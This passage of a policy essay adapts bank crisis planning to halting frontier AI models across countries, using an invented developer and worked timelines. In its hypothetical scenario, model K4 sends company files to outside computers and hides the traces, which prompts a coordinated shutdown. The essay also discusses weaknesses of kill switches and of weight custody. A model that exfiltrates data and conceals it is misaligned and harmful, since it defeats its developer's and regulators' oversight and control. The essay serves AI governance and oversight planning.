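The section on staff would list the jobs needed to run K3 and guard the weights, perhaps 80 of them, and set retention pay in advance. Someone would also have to check these employees' nationalities, because the June order barred Anthropic's own foreign employees from the two models. Guidelight's definition of a containment plan covers who may keep working with the model, and a developer could publish this by job title rather than by name.

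Neither SB 53 nor the EU AI Act requires reserves. In the earlier example, essential services and custody cost $350 million a month. A plan that covers several countries also has to specify where the money is held. If guarding and maintaining the sealed weights costs $5 million a month in each host country, Kestrel Row could deposit $15 million each in Norway and Singapore, enough for three months. The guards would still be paid if Toronto stopped sending money, as Lehman's parent stopped sending it to its London company.

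Finally, the plan should include exercises. Mehta suggests staging emergencies, such as an insider trying to steal a model, and measuring how soon the right people find out and how long the intruder keeps access. An examiner could arrive at Kestrel Row without warning at three in the morning, ask the staff to find every copy of K4, and record how many they find. Stopping the real service would hurt customers, so the staff could practise the shutdown on a small test copy in each data centre. The examiner would publish the times and keep the locations secret.

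### The crisis management group

The obvious chair of a bank's crisis management group is the home authority that supervises the bank. The United States has no such authority for AI developers. Mehta suggests that the Commerce Department's export-control agency could receive reports and CAISI could do the technical work, but accepts that neither has a legal mandate for this. According to Coleman (2026), in *Coleman’s AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)*, a June 2026 executive order provided for classified benchmarks to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", and for a voluntary process to review them. The officials who run that process could chair a group that prepares for safety closures. In a financial failure, a bankruptcy judge would be in charge but can't sit on a standing committee, so the Justice Department's US Trustee Program, which oversees bankruptcy cases, could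 attend instead.

Full membership in the crisis management group could go to any country that held a copy of the newest model's weights or at least a tenth of the developer's computing capacity. A country that only relied on the service would join an outer group. The table applies these tests to Kestrel Row and counts a customer as critical if it needs more than a week to switch.

| Country | Share of computing capacity | Copy of K4's weights | Critical customers | Place in the group |
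|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | None | Backup | 12 | Home authority |
| Norway | 55% | Yes | 8 | Full member |
| Singapore | 45% | Yes | 10 | Full member |
| United Kingdom | None | For research | 6 | Full member |
| Philippines | None | No | 9 | Outer group |

A membership test based on computing capacity alone would leave out the United Kingdom, where somebody has to secure the researchers' copy. A bank's crisis management group might well ignore the Philippines, since Kestrel Row has no company or assets there. For a large developer, though, the outer group could include most of the world. A group that large would leak, so outer members would learn of a halt only when it began, and would then receive instructions for moving their critical customers to the fallback.

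Full members would sign a secrecy agreement covering the register of weights and the evidence behind a halt. This evidence can be more dangerous than a bank's cash figures, because a full description of a jailbreak also shows readers how to use it. Members would not exchange the weights themselves or users' data, which Mehta's reporting format also excludes. Mehta also worries that a government could use the reports to spy on developers' capabilities or force them to work with its intelligence services, and proposes a law that limits use of the data to safety purposes, with penalties for violations. Such a law would bind only the government that passed it, so the other members would have to accept the same limit in the agreement.

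The members would also need a rule for recognising the home authority's order. Each could pass a law giving a foreign halt immediate effect for 72 hours, after which its own officials would decide whether to extend it. They could refuse an order that treated their users worse than the home country's, much as the Bank of England can refuse to recognise a foreign resolution that treats British creditors worse. The June order against Anthropic would have failed this test, because it barred only foreigners. Where a country has no such law, the halt clause in the cloud company's contract could partly replace it. If a host country found the danger first, it could stop the copy on its own territory and warn the home authority.

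### Seventy-two hours at Kestrel Row

On a Tuesday at 10 a.m. in Toronto, Kestrel Row's testers confirm that K4 has been sending company files to outside computers and hiding the traces. They find nothing wrong with K3. The Canadian authority decides that K4 has to stop everywhere. It is 3 p.m. in London, 4 p.m. in Oslo and 10 p.m. in Singapore.

Suppose first that there is no plan. Kestrel Row shuts down its own chatbot within an hour. The cloud company in Norway asks its lawyers whether a Canadian order binds it, and keeps selling K4 for 30 hours while they discuss the question. Its staff then switch off K3 as well, because they are not sure which computers run which model. In Singapore the night technician has no authority to stop a customer's service, so it runs until his manager arrives at 7 a.m. and turns everything off. Nobody in Toronto remembers the researchers' copy in London until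 Thursday at noon.

With the plan, the Canadian authority calls the other full members at once. By noon they have told both cloud companies to stop K4, as existing contracts provide, and Kestrel Row has shut down its chatbot. An hour later a named employee in London has sealed the researchers' copy, which was on the register. K3 runs on separate computers and the critical customers have already tested it, so each of them can switch to it after about two hours without a model.

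| Hours after the decision | Without a plan | With a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Kestrel Row's own chatbot stops | 1 | 2 |
| Norwegian company stops K4 | 30 | 2 |
| Singaporean company stops K4 | 9 | 2 |
| London copy sealed | 50 | 3 |
| All four added together | 90 | 9 |
| Hours without any model, all 45 critical customers | 2,289 | 90 |

The last row assumes that the Norwegian company serves 26 of the critical customers and the Singaporean company serves 19, and that without a plan these customers get nothing back before Friday morning.

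Kestrel Row's chatbot runs an hour longer with the plan because the authority calls the other members before shutting it down. If K4 were attacking somebody, Toronto should shut down what it controls first and call the others afterwards. On Wednesday, independent testers start examining K4, and the home authority shows the members its evidence. The foreign recognition lapses at noon on Friday unless each member extends it.

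These figures are invented, and the run with the plan assumes everyone does as agreed. Singapore might refuse to stop K4, for example because its port depends on it. A tested fallback gives it less reason to refuse. Kestrel Row could also encrypt the weights so that each data centre needs a new key every day. Either government could withhold the key, and a restart would need both to agree. Someone who controlled the computers could still extract the weights, given enough time. The daily key would also give the home government the kind of kill switch European politicians complained about in June. If only the newest model needed the key, hosts could keep running the older one.

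The plan would work differently if Kestrel Row had run out of money that Tuesday. K4 could keep running, and the cloud companies would mainly want to know who would pay them on Wednesday. They might cut off service after the first missed payment, so the plan's reserve would pay for essential services while a court looked for a buyer. An administrator would still need the register, because they couldn't sell K4 to one buyer as its sole owner without knowing who else had a copy.

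### Who would check the plan

Supervisors work inside the largest banks all year, so they can compare a living will with what they see. Nobody in government knows an AI developer that well, and an official who received Kestrel Row's register could not tell whether a copy was missing from it.

The developers have offered a partial remedy. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for permanent outside evaluators inside the companies. Anthropic committed to having them, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. *Companies need to prove their safety measures work*, an opinion article in the Hindustan Times, compares this to the continuous scrutiny of banks but argues that it should not remain a private arrangement between the companies and non-profits such as METR. An evaluator who works under a contract can see only what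 the company allows. The article notes that the outside investigators at OpenAI had trouble getting the full dataset and could not question the model involved.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, would instead put federal examiners inside the developers, with full access to their facilities and models. It cites the oversight of large financial institutions and nuclear power plants as precedents. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier developers in the United States and suggests that government testers might be faster and more independent than new private ones. A team of 20 at each developer would require only 100 people, but the developers also want to hire these people. The examiners would have to review data-centre contracts and backups as well as the models' behaviour.

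### Trade secrets and foreign governments

A developer might refuse to tell foreign officials where it keeps its most valuable files. The home authority could hold the full register and give each host only the page for its own territory. It could also encrypt the pages and give hosts the key when a halt began. That would protect the locations better, but hosts couldn't check their pages beforehand and might not discover a wrong address until the crisis had begun.

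The concentration of developers in a few countries is harder to overcome. The threat of retaliation restrains countries that have global banks of their own, but most countries will only ever be hosts to AI developers. When Britain asked for an exemption in June, it had nothing to offer in exchange. A country with cheap electricity or many customers has more influence, and could insist on a place in the group before it approved a data centre or signed a government contract. The Philippines, in the example, could do little if Toronto left it out. Mehta considers full international agreement unrealistic, but thinks common basic standards in the United States, the European Union and one other major jurisdiction would discourage developers from moving to places with looser rules.

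China is the other main home country. TechCentral notes that Hassabis did not explain how a body based in the United States could make Chinese developers submit their models. Crisis management groups would avoid part of this problem because each would cover one company. A group for an American developer would need no Chinese member if the company has no weights or data centres in China, and China could run groups for its own developers. Finance offers some precedent, since China belongs to the FSB and several of its banks are on the G-SIB list.

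No country gains much from the collapse of another country's global bank, but a government that halts its leading AI developer may fear that it is helping a rival country. Crisis management groups would not remove that fear, though they could make a halt shorter and a restart easier, which might reduce it a little. They also could not shut down a model whose weights the developer has already published.

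### The years it took in finance

More than thirteen years passed between Lehman's failure and the deadline for most G-SIBs to meet the TLAC standard in full. A year later, the Swiss authorities chose not to use their resolution plan for Credit Suisse. Mehta estimates that AI capabilities advance in cycles of weeks to quarters, and thinks supervisors will have much less time to make judgements than they do in banking.

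Definitions could cause further delay. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, but four years later officials still had not settled on a definition of an incident serious enough to report, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. A law on AI closures would face a similar argument over what counts as a danger.

A developer could write its register, halt clauses and list of fallbacks within months, without new law. In the Kestrel Row example, these three measures account for most of the improvement. Governments could form a crisis management group and sign a secrecy agreement without a treaty, as bank authorities did, though some would first have to change their own secrecy laws. Legislatures would have to pass recognition laws and make reserves compulsory, which would probably take years.

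The quick measures are also the easiest to abandon. According to TechCentral, Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, has pointed out that bodies such as the Basel Committee worked because non-compliance carried real penalties. Mehta would start with a voluntary pilot and use the lessons from it to write a law, but warns that a hostile government could later take over the reporting system. Mehta therefore wants the system to have limits on the use of its data from the start, along with an expiry date so that it ends unless the legislature renews it.

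Critics of bank living wills would add that people might not open the plan in an emergency. Regular drills would help, since the staff on duty would already have used it. But staff drills would give the home authority little practice at the harder decision of whether to stop a profitable service on incomplete evidence, so the ministers and senior officials who would make that decision should take part too.
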